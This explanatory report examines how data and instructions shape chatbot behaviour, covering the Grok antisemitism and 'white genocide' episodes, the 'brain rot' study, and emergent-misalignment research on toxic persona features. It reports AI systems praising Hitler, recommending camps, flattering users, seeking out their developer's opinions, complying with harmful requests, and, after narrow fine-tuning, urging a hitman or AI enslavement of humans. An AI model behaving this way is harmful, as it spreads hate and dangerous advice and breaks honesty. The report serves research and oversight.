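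### Learning from real conversations since 2025

Later research supports caution about using users' replies to a chatbot as a reward. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined two public collections of real conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, and concluded that users' reactions help researchers understand users but are a noisy signal for training. In one conversation, a user got a model to break its safety rules and then praised the result. A developer who treated all praise as a reward would train the model to break those rules again.

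Personalisation may also encourage sycophancy. In its first account, OpenAI proposed giving users more control over ChatGPT's personality, including through real-time feedback. In its second, it said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so broadly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites research reporting that earlier interactions often make models more sycophantic, and that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic and less accurate. Developers therefore need to test for flattery in long conversations with memory switched on, as well as in answers to single questions.

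## Grok, July 2025: a chatbot that copied the posts around it

OpenAI's update changed GPT-4o's weights, which made it more flattering. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started praising Hitler on the social network X, and xAI said that the underlying model did not cause this.

When X users tag @grok in a post, Grok replies publicly, often in fewer than 450 characters. It reads the thread and can search X and the web, so strangers write much of its context. Alex Mahadevan, of the journalism organisation Poynter, believes xAI also trained Grok partly on X posts, as reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Hostile posts could therefore affect its answers through the weights, the context or both.

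### From the announcement to the apology

In June, Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence since 2016 had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, which is true according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 21 June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real.

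On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Grok began giving slanted answers the next day. Fast Company (2025) quotes one in which it told a user that "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity" spoil Hollywood films. When someone in the thread asked whether a particular group was behind this, Grok named Jewish executives. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi places that exchange before Grok's praise of Hitler.

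On Sunday 6 July xAI added lines to Grok's published system prompt, including instructions for it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. By Tuesday morning Fortune (2025) was reporting complaints about a rightward tilt in Grok's answers, one of which called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

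At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds @grok. The worst posts came on Tuesday. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok identified the person in a screenshot as the account's owner and added a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish surnames. The identification was almost certainly wrong, because NPR found what appears to be the source of the screenshot in a TikTok video from 2021. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Someone then asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem. Grok named Hitler, and in another reply it recommended camps.

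Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. A user had apparently offered it that name as one of two choices, though thezvi thinks such a trick would not have worked on other chatbots.

xAI noticed the posts on Tuesday morning but did not disable @grok until 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, about 16 hours after the update. At around 3 p.m. Grok had called its posts an error from "an earlier model iteration", which is poor evidence because a chatbot has no inside knowledge of how its developers built it. An hour later its account said that xAI was removing posts and had acted to block hate speech before publication. xAI also deleted the "politically incorrect" line that day. For a while Grok answered only with images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*.

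Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". He later blamed "a system prompt regression", PC Gamer reports. xAI apologised late on 11 July for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed the code update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). On 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (quoted in Maginative, 2025).

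### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

Two months earlier, a changed instruction had clearly caused another episode, in which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI said on 15 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

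An instruction placed before every conversation, rather than hostile threads or training, explains why Grok would answer a question about a baseball player's pay by discussing attacks on South African farmers. The July episode is harder to explain because many of the hostile replies had some connection to the thread.

### Instruction, context or training

The Dutch website *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement about July. According to the statement, the update triggered old code that added a list of discarded instructions to what Grok read. xAI then ran ablations, meaning that it removed parts of the list and checked whether the bad replies stopped. It blamed three lines:

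- Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language and "reflect that in your response".
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

xAI said that these lines made Grok reinforce hate speech already in a thread, and that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk seems to contradict this, but he was writing about how hard it was to make Grok neither too left-wing nor a Nazi. The next day he complained that the internet has far more left-wing than right-wing text and not much in the middle. He was mainly explaining why he couldn't get the politics he wanted from a prompt.

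Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the posts, because developers first train language models on unfiltered online text. He thought the new instructions had made Grok more likely to reproduce some of it.

Three experiments could help separate these explanations:

| Experiment | If the instructions were enough | If Grok copied the thread | If training supplied the hostility |
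|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and threads, without the instructions | Hostile replies stop | They become rarer if the instructions encouraged copying | Some remain |
| Same model and instructions, with friendly threads | Hostile replies continue | They stop | Some continue |
| Same instructions and threads, with another company's model | About as hostile | About as hostile | Less hostile if that model had cleaner data or better post-training |

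xAI ran the first experiment. After deleting the instructions, it simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies and said it had confirmed that the problem was gone. It published no figures, but other evidence supports its account. The praise of Hitler began after the update, and xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. thezvi had likewise heard of no such behaviour from the private version of Grok.

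However, this experiment can't show that training was irrelevant. Suppose the instructions multiply the odds of a hostile reply by 100. A model that gives hostile replies 0.1% of the time without the instructions would give them about 9% of the time with them, while a model that starts at 0.001% would reach only 0.1%. Deleting the instructions would make either model look harmless again, even though the first would still be 100 times as likely as the second to give a hostile reply.

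The evidence is mixed on the second question, how much Grok's replies depended on the thread. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into some of its worst replies, which fits xAI's explanation that Grok mirrored the posts around it. But observers also saw Grok make antisemitic comments that nobody in the thread had obviously asked for, and the remark about the surname seems to have been one. Screenshots can't settle the question because, as thezvi points out, users can put invisible instructions in their messages.

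The Hollywood answers are a bigger problem for xAI's explanation because they came before the update of 7 July. The first also came before the published "politically incorrect" line. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that xAI had recently removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. Without those warnings, Grok might more easily have treated a troll's claims as fact, but their removal doesn't account for every early answer either.

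The third experiment would reveal the most about Grok's training, and outsiders could try it because xAI has published the instructions. thezvi was confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave this way, but he wrote before xAI disclosed the other lines and did not report a test. He suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned Grok, perhaps causing emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

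Other models contain such material too. Jeffay (2026) reports in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* that Israeli researchers found popular chatbots more likely to associate Jews with privilege and dominance and less likely to associate them with warmth. The same instructions might therefore bring out some hostility in another company's model, though not necessarily as much.

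The New York Times also tested Grok for political slant. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, the interface for programmers, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it associated the left with more violent incidents.

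By 11 July xAI's changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The answers that moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion. A version without X's prompts gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The prompts therefore affected Grok's politics, though not always in the direction Musk wanted. The experiment used survey questions, so it doesn't show how the model would have responded in a hostile thread.

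The evidence suggests that the instructions and threads triggered Grok's praise of Hitler, and that Grok had learned the material for it in training. It is unclear whether that training made Grok much more susceptible to such triggers than other models.

A few days later, context alone caused a smaller problem. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the new Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname, and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its name. Grok's earlier posts had become web text that a newer model could retrieve. Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The model had inferred that it should agree with its company. xAI changed the prompts to discourage both behaviors.

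### What xAI and governments did

xAI deleted the old instructions, reworked the surrounding system and said it had added monitoring and checks before release. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the revised prompts. They told Grok to treat viewpoints from X users, as well as the media, as biased, which addressed the copying directly. They also allowed Grok to ignore demands for a partisan answer. xAI kept the "politically incorrect" line but now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", so it evidently did not consider that line the main culprit.

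xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts, without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). It also published little about Grok's training data, so outsiders could not check whether Musk was right about the "garbage".

Publishing the system prompt did not protect users in July, because separate code added the harmful instructions. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tested a way to detect such changes from a chatbot's answers alone:

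1. Ask the same questions several times on two dates, and use software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Average the lists for each date and measure how similar the two averages are.
3. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two dates many times, measuring the similarity again after each shuffle.
4. Calculate p, the share of shuffles in which the similarity is as low as in the real data or lower. If p is below 0.05, conclude that the chatbot has changed.

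Kröger and Barkett tried this on Grok 4's published prompt and a version edited to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The method detected the edit in all 37 comparisons that included it and raised no false alarm in the other 13. They could not test the altered prompt from May because xAI never released it. The method may also react to harmless changes, such as a typing error, so an auditor would still have to find out what changed and whether it mattered.

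Governments mostly responded to Grok's comments about their own politicians. Maginative reports that Poland said it would refer xAI to the European Commission after Grok made offensive comments about Polish politicians, and that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan. The US Defense Department nevertheless gave xAI a contract the same month.

Ground News, a news aggregator, mentions a French investigation in 2025 into Holocaust denial by Grok. It also reports that in January 2026 the European Union began investigating whether xAI was complying with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By then Grok had also caused a scandal over sexualised images, which was probably a more immediate reason for the EU's investigation than the posts of July 2025.

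### Later tests for antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six models between August and October 2025. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats about anti-Jewish claims, anti-Zionist claims and extremist ideas. Tom's Guide reported that Grok came last with 21 points out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80.

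The ADL scored how well models recognised and countered harmful ideas, so a low score does not mean that Grok produced hateful content unprompted. A model could lose points by summarising an antisemitic document without objecting to it. Grok recognised bias well when asked survey questions but failed at interpreting images, and it scored zero on five of 15 tests, according to Ground News. Some of its low score may therefore reflect weakness at particular tasks. One of the three categories also depends on which criticism of Zionism is antisemitic, and people disagree about that.

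In a later experiment, Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism as firmly as the scoring scale allowed when talking to a user sympathetic to the Nazi period, even after the user pressed for a direct answer. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested Grok and five other systems with scripted users who revealed their views over seven messages, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies.

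This is reassuring, but Timoneda ran only 50 conversations for each type of scripted user. Even if Grok gave a bad reply in 6% of such conversations, a set of 50 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The scripted users also did not try to trick Grok with forced choices or surround it with other people's hostile posts, as happened on X.

Results in English may not carry over to other languages. In July 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported an ADL finding that the most widely used chatbots all rejected antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English.

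### Later tests for political slant

Timoneda found clearer skew on other topics. Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 85% of its answers about abortion. When it did take one, it moved towards the views of conservative users but not those of liberal users. On a scale where 0 means abortion should always be illegal and 10 means it should always be legal, its answers averaged about 0.1 for strong conservatives and 4 for strong liberals. Grok was also the only system whose answers about gun control shifted with the user's views on abortion.

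On climate change, a score of 10 meant agreement with the scientific consensus. Grok scored 9.6 when it knew nothing about the user but only 6.8 when the user was a strong sceptic. Depending on how sceptical the user was, 22% or 31% of its answers took the sceptic's side outright. Four of the other systems gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers.

Timoneda had also run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, so the two versions can be compared. Grok 3 accommodated both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives when it took a position. Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals. But if refusals count as a neutral 5, the two versions' overall averages are 5.1 and 4.7, so an ordinary bias score would barely show the change. The comparison can't show whether xAI intended the change.

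Tests that do not vary the user's politics have less consistent results. PsyPost describes a study by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia, who found Grok-4's views on controversial topics close to those of other leading models. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 leans towards urgent action on climate change, though slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Grok was more likely than GPT-5.4 mini to help write text arguing for moderation, but no more likely to adopt that view as its own opinion. Prompt wording also affected both models' measured stances.

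*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence on Grok mixed, noting that some evaluations place it with the left-leaning majority of models while another found it the only right-leaning one of eight. Timoneda's results suggest one reason for such disagreement, since a test that never reveals the user's politics can't detect a model that favours one side only when it has that information.

Timoneda also accessed Grok through the API. The Times had found that a version without X's prompts was much more neutral than the public one, so the bot on X may be more slanted than the API results suggest. Grok's developer, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, has released three versions after Grok 4.3, most recently Grok 4.7 in September 2026.

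## Training experiments with viral posts and harmful advice

thezvi suspected that fine-tuning had made Grok behave badly in general, but outsiders could not check this. In an experiment, researchers choose the training text themselves and can compare the model with an earlier copy. Several recent experiments of this kind help to answer whether bad text changes a model's character or only its style.

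Style here means length, vocabulary and tone. Character means tendencies that carry over to subjects the training text did not cover. A model that writes insults after training on insults may have changed only in style. If a model learns to give wrong advice about car repairs and then also recommends robbing a bank, the change extends beyond style.

### Viral posts and weaker reasoning

"Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental dullness that people blame on trivial online content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025, since revised), Xing, Hong and colleagues looked for something similar in language models. They continued pretraining four finished models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, on real posts from X. They then trained each model on 5,000 examples of following instructions so that it could still answer test questions.

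They ran one series of experiments on engagement and another on quality. In the engagement series, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. In the quality series, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, treating conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about an enviable life as junk. Human judges agreed with its labels 76% of the time. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens. The researchers also tried mixtures of junk and control posts.

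The best-known result is from a test in which the models answered school science questions by reasoning step by step. Llama 3 8B got 77.2% right before the training, 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the viral ones. The other three models scored about 4 to 7 points lower after viral posts than after control posts.

The choice of control makes Llama's drop look larger. When Xing and colleagues trained the model on ordinary web pages or randomly chosen posts instead, it scored just under 67%. The model trained on viral posts scored fewer than 10 points below those versions, rather than 15.

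Much of the drop also seems to reflect a change in how the model writes. The model trained on viral posts gave no reasoning in three-quarters of its wrong answers. When it answered the same questions without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 41.6%, compared with 46.2% for the control model, a much smaller gap than with it. Short posts may teach a model to answer briefly, but that explains at most part of the change, because a model trained on short posts of any popularity omitted its reasoning in only 30% of its wrong answers.

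The habit of skipping steps was hard to remove. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged model on 50,000 instruction examples instead of 5,000, and it still scored about 17 points below the original. They conclude that the damage is deep. But a persistent habit would also keep the score low, so the result does not show that the model lost its ability to reason.

The safety results come closer to showing a change in values. GPT-4o rated Llama's compliance with harmful requests on a scale up to 100. This risk score was 61.4 before training, 68.0 after training on the control posts and 88.8 after training on the viral ones. Training on randomly chosen posts raised it to 83.1, so most of the increase did not depend on selecting viral posts.

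The effect also did not depend on the posts being very hostile. A classifier gave the viral posts an average toxicity of 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for the control posts. Llama probably became more compliant because the new training weakened what it had learned in post-training. The study therefore provides little evidence about what training on openly hostile posts would do.

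### What the psychopathy scores measure

Xing and colleagues also reported that training on viral posts increased "dark traits" such as psychopathy. They used TRAIT, a test that Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* The test describes 8,000 everyday situations and offers four responses to each, two typical of people who have a trait strongly and two typical of people who have it weakly. A model's score is the percentage of "strong" responses it chooses, so choosing at random gives a score of about 50. Psychopathy in this test covers impulsiveness, thrill-seeking, low empathy and low anxiety.

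The table gives the psychopathy scores of all four models.

| Model | Before training | Control posts | Viral posts | High-quality posts | Low-quality posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Llama's score rose by 73.5 points after training on viral posts, but also by 37.5 points after training on long posts that nobody had liked, so about half of the rise was not due to virality. The extra instruction examples don't explain the rise either, because the "before" model was trained on them too.

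The other models barely changed, apart from Qwen3 4B, whose score fell sharply after every kind of training. Its original scores on several unrelated traits were close to 50, so it may have been answering almost at random. Llama accounts for 78% of the total difference between training on viral and control posts across the four models.

The psychopathy score also did not rise steadily with the share of junk. In the quality series, Llama scored 25.8 with no junk, then 27.3, 23.5, 9.3 and 46.1 as the share rose to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. In the engagement series, the score fell from 39.7 to 29.4 at 50% junk, then rose to 74.1 at 80%. These swings suggest that the score depends heavily on chance differences between training runs.

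Guessing could explain the rise to 39.7 only if Llama guessed on about 78% of the psychopathy questions. Guessing that often throughout the test would also have lowered its conscientiousness score from 89 to about 59, but that score stayed at 89. Guessing also can't produce a score of 75.7.

Weakened post-training is a better explanation, since Lee and colleagues found that post-training lowers the dark traits. Yet Llama's narcissism score fell from 33.5 to 21.9 after training on the control posts, which conflicts with this explanation. Llama did choose callous or reckless actions more often after training on viral posts, but the evidence that viral posts have this effect on models in general is weak.

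The word "psychopathy" suggests a stable personality, but a questionnaire can't establish that a model has one. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, a 2026 study that also uses TRAIT, describes models as lacking a persistent internal personality. Small changes to a test can alter the result. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, eight models changed their choice on 28% of the questions about dark traits.

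Questionnaires that ask a model to describe itself can also be poor predictors of its behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.09) between models' self-descriptions and 151 people's ratings of their writing. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that self-descriptions poorly predicted what models chose in matching scenarios. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that self-descriptions predicted sycophancy within the same conversation but not in a separate one.

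TRAIT avoids part of this problem by having the model choose what to do in a situation. Two psychology professionals identified the intended trait level of its answer options 97.5% of the time. But GPT-4 wrote those options, and the model can only choose among them. Researchers would have to give Llama open questions and read its answers to find out whether viral posts changed its conduct.

### Bad code and broad misbehaviour

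Research on emergent misalignment does use open questions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model about other things, such as boredom, marriage and what it would do as ruler of the world.

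About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or malicious in ways nobody had requested. The fine-tuned model recommended hiring a hitman to deal with a husband, said that AI should enslave humans, and praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

The training examples contained only code, so the model can't have copied these opinions from them. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. They infer that the original model learned from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from their content.

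Their other control used secure code, but it shared fewer than 5% of its requests with the insecure set, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Differences in the requests could therefore have affected the comparison. Later researchers avoided this problem by pairing the same questions with good and bad answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* collected 41 sets of training examples that researchers had reported to cause the effect, 30 of which include such pairs.

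The behaviour GPT-4o learned in training extended to new subjects, but it appeared most readily when the format resembled the training data. The model gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked it to reply in a code-like format.

### Finding and steering a "toxic persona"

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside such models for an explanation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

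As a model handles each token, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, h. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each a is its strength at that moment. The dictionary held 2.1 million features, but the autoencoder could use only 64 for any one token. This limit pushes it to find features that each correspond to something recognisable. Li and colleagues had to choose toxicity in advance to steer their 4chan models away from it. A sparse autoencoder produces its dictionary without such a choice, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature means.

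They narrowed the dictionary down in four steps:

1. Give 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and rank the features by how much their average strength increased.
2. Take the 1,000 features near the top and steer the original model along each one. This means replacing h with h + αd, where α sets how hard to push.
3. Keep the features that cause the most misalignment while no more than 10% of the answers become incoherent, and check that pushing the other way (a negative α) makes the misaligned models behave better.
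4. Read the passages that activate each remaining feature most strongly, and give it a name.

Of the ten features that remained, the one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about the houses they had shelled. In chats, it was active when users told a model to play a character without rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. The name is approximate, since another of its top passages was a newspaper report about an award for sexist remarks. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm.

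Steering is stronger evidence than the passages because it tests cause and effect. Adding the toxic persona feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Adding the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, although adding a sarcasm feature did increase those errors.

Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character is more likely to give such advice, and the model then takes on the character's other behaviour too. A commenter on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a post about fine-tuning on crude jokes, describes the process as roughly a Bayesian update, in which each example changes the odds of each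 character.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the odds are 1 to 9,999 that the model is playing a villain. The villain gives bad advice half the time and the helpful assistant 1% of the time, so each example of bad advice multiplies the odds by 50. After three examples, they are about 12 to 1 in the villain's favour. Real training adjusts the weights in small steps and uses thousands of examples, but it shifts the model in the same direction. The idea also explains why training on insecure code was harmless when the user had requested the code. If a villain and a helpful teacher would both supply it, the example barely changes the odds.

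Two further results support this account. When Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers, it developed the same broad misbehaviour. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, so the villain's other traits must already have been in the model. The model also sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

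The change was also easy to reverse. Retraining the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, though this version still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Both repairs were much quicker than repairing Llama after it was trained on viral posts, perhaps because fine-tuning on insecure code had changed which character the model played and damaged little else.

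Developers could use the feature as an early warning, because it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until bad health advice made up 25% of the examples, or insecure code made up 75%.

### A new character or a disrupted model

The experiment with crude jokes tested whether harmless training examples can also lead a model to give harmful answers. A researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 correct but scatological answers, such as "dog poo" for something one might find on a pavement. The model occasionally gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including advice to mix household cleaning products. A version trained on normal answers to the same questions did so less often.

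Some commenters thought that training on the jokes had made the model adopt a more chaotic character. Others thought that any unusual text might disturb what the model had learned about safety, and the scatological answers were further from what the model would normally write. But one commenter rewrote the answers in mystical language that was at least as unusual and reported a weaker effect, so unusual text alone probably doesn't explain the result. Owain Evans, one of the discoverers of emergent misalignment, added that even harmless fine-tuning can produce misaligned answers 1% to 2% of the time, so small effects need to be compared with a control.

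In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had four models play 100 different people and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating each question ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably, so it had not simply become less capable.

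Averaged over the four models, a measure of how consistently they answered as the same person fell by 75% after training on insecure code, but also by 60% after training on secure code. Most of this instability therefore came from fine-tuning itself. The same effect may have influenced Llama's psychopathy score, which rose even after training on the control posts. Such damage can occur alongside a shift towards a villain, and Costa and Vicente think both occur.

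### Villains in human and machine-written text

If models learn malicious characters from the web, training on more web text about such characters might make the models act like them. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first repeated the search for features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering along a feature for a harmful persona made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Features picked at random from the same ranking had almost no effect.

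The companies have not disclosed these models' training data, so the researchers searched a million documents from a public web collection. The documents that most activated the harmful features often described fictional villains, domination and coercive control. Others had no obviously harmful subject and shared only a mocking or cynical tone. Many came from blogs, political opinion posts and fan pages about fictional characters.

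They then built training sets from 1,000 of these documents in two ways. For the human-written set, a model wrote a question to fit each document, and GPT-4o mini removed leftover web formatting while keeping the document's content and tone. For the synthetic set, GPT-4o mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. As a control, they made synthetic pairs from random documents.

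The table shows the results for two Gemma models trained at the highest learning rate. The learning rate sets how strongly each example changes the weights. A judge model marked answers as misaligned only if they were also coherent.

| Training text | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 2 9B, incoherent | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 2.3% | 73.3% | 4.6% | 32.1% |
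| Synthetic pairs from the same documents | 6.3% | 16.3% | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from random documents | 3.8% | similar to the row above | 4.0% | similar to the row above |

The 4.6% rate was the highest that human-written documents produced in any of the three models tested. At lower learning rates, the answers were usually more coherent but rarely misaligned. Synthetic pairs caused clear misalignment with few incoherent answers. Pairs made from documents chosen for one Gemma model also caused misalignment in the other.

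Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a character the model learned in pretraining to the assistant role, the part the model plays when it answers a user, rather than creating a new character. A synthetic question-and-answer pair does this efficiently because it shows an assistant answering as a villain would, while a blog post about a villain only teaches the model more about villains.

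The numbers support this reading less firmly than the headline comparison suggests, though it remains plausible. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so a model that writes a lot of nonsense has fewer answers that could count. Among coherent answers alone, the rates for Gemma 3 are 6.7% after human text and 11.5% after synthetic pairs. For Gemma 2 they are 8.6% and 7.5%, so the difference disappears. These rates come from few answers, and barely coherent text may look malicious by accident. The researchers also didn't try the human documents at the middle learning rate, which gave Gemma 2 its best result with synthetic pairs.

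The researchers attribute more of the effect to the villainous content than to the synthetic format. This holds for Gemma 3, where random documents produced 4.0% and the selected ones 10.4%, but not for Gemma 2, where random documents account for more than half of the 6.3%.

Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the language model's wording. They also did not test whether adding or removing the documents during pretraining would change anything. The testing method is open to dispute because it relies on eight questions, a judge model and fixed cut-offs. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on emergent misalignment and similar behaviour often needs stronger evidence before developers or regulators base decisions on it.

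OpenAI's earlier tests with human text gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's wrong answers to mathematics problems and on flawed code from real projects. Misaligned answers appeared only together with incoherent ones, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Harmless human text had nearly the same effect. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers before training, misaligned and incoherent answers both became rarer. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to cause much of the incoherence, which would help explain why Vetter and colleagues got clearer results from machine-written pairs. But wrong mathematics is not malicious, so these tests could not show whether training on hostile human answers would produce a hostile assistant.

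### Why hostile human posts worked elsewhere

These results differ from those for GPT-4chan and the models that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on partisan tweets, which human posts clearly made more hostile. The main difference between the studies is what the researchers measured. GPT-4chan wrote new forum posts, and the partisan models completed sentences about "us" and "them". Both tasks involve continuing text like the model's training text, so a change of style is enough to make the output hostile. Vetter and colleagues tested whether an assistant would give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

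The models and the amount of text also differed. Kilcher trained GPT-J, which had no assistant role, on more than 130 million posts. Vetter and colleagues used at most 1,000 documents on models already trained as assistants. When they used uncleaned documents, the models often produced text that resembled a web page instead of answering the question. The human text strongly changed the models' style but did not give the assistant a consistent new character.

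Human replies may have a stronger effect than human documents. Wichers and colleagues trained a base model on Reddit exchanges, which had the form of a conversation but no machine-written wording, and the model became more abusive. This suggests that the form can be enough to teach hostility, at least towards the person in the conversation. But the researchers measured harassment in similar debates, so they did not show that the model would also give dangerous advice about medicine or money.

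For a developer, the form of hostile text therefore matters as well as the amount. Documents about villains may affect an assistant less than the same number of answers written in a villain's voice, and a toxicity filter can miss those answers because bad advice is often polite. Chat logs and forum replies need particular care because they show one speaker responding to another. Vetter and colleagues propose having people write questions and answers based on the same villainous documents. If training on those pairs made an assistant misaligned but still coherent, the conversational form would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the likely cause would be something about machine-written text.

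## Taking sides: loyalty to groups and nations in language models

Psychologists call the habit of speaking better of "us" ingroup solidarity, and the habit of speaking worse of "them" outgroup hostility. People show both even when the groups are trivial, such as admirers of the painter Klee and admirers of Kandinsky. A chatbot with the same habits could favor one side in its account of a strike or a border dispute without using any word that a toxicity filter would catch.

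### Counting sentences about "us" and "them"

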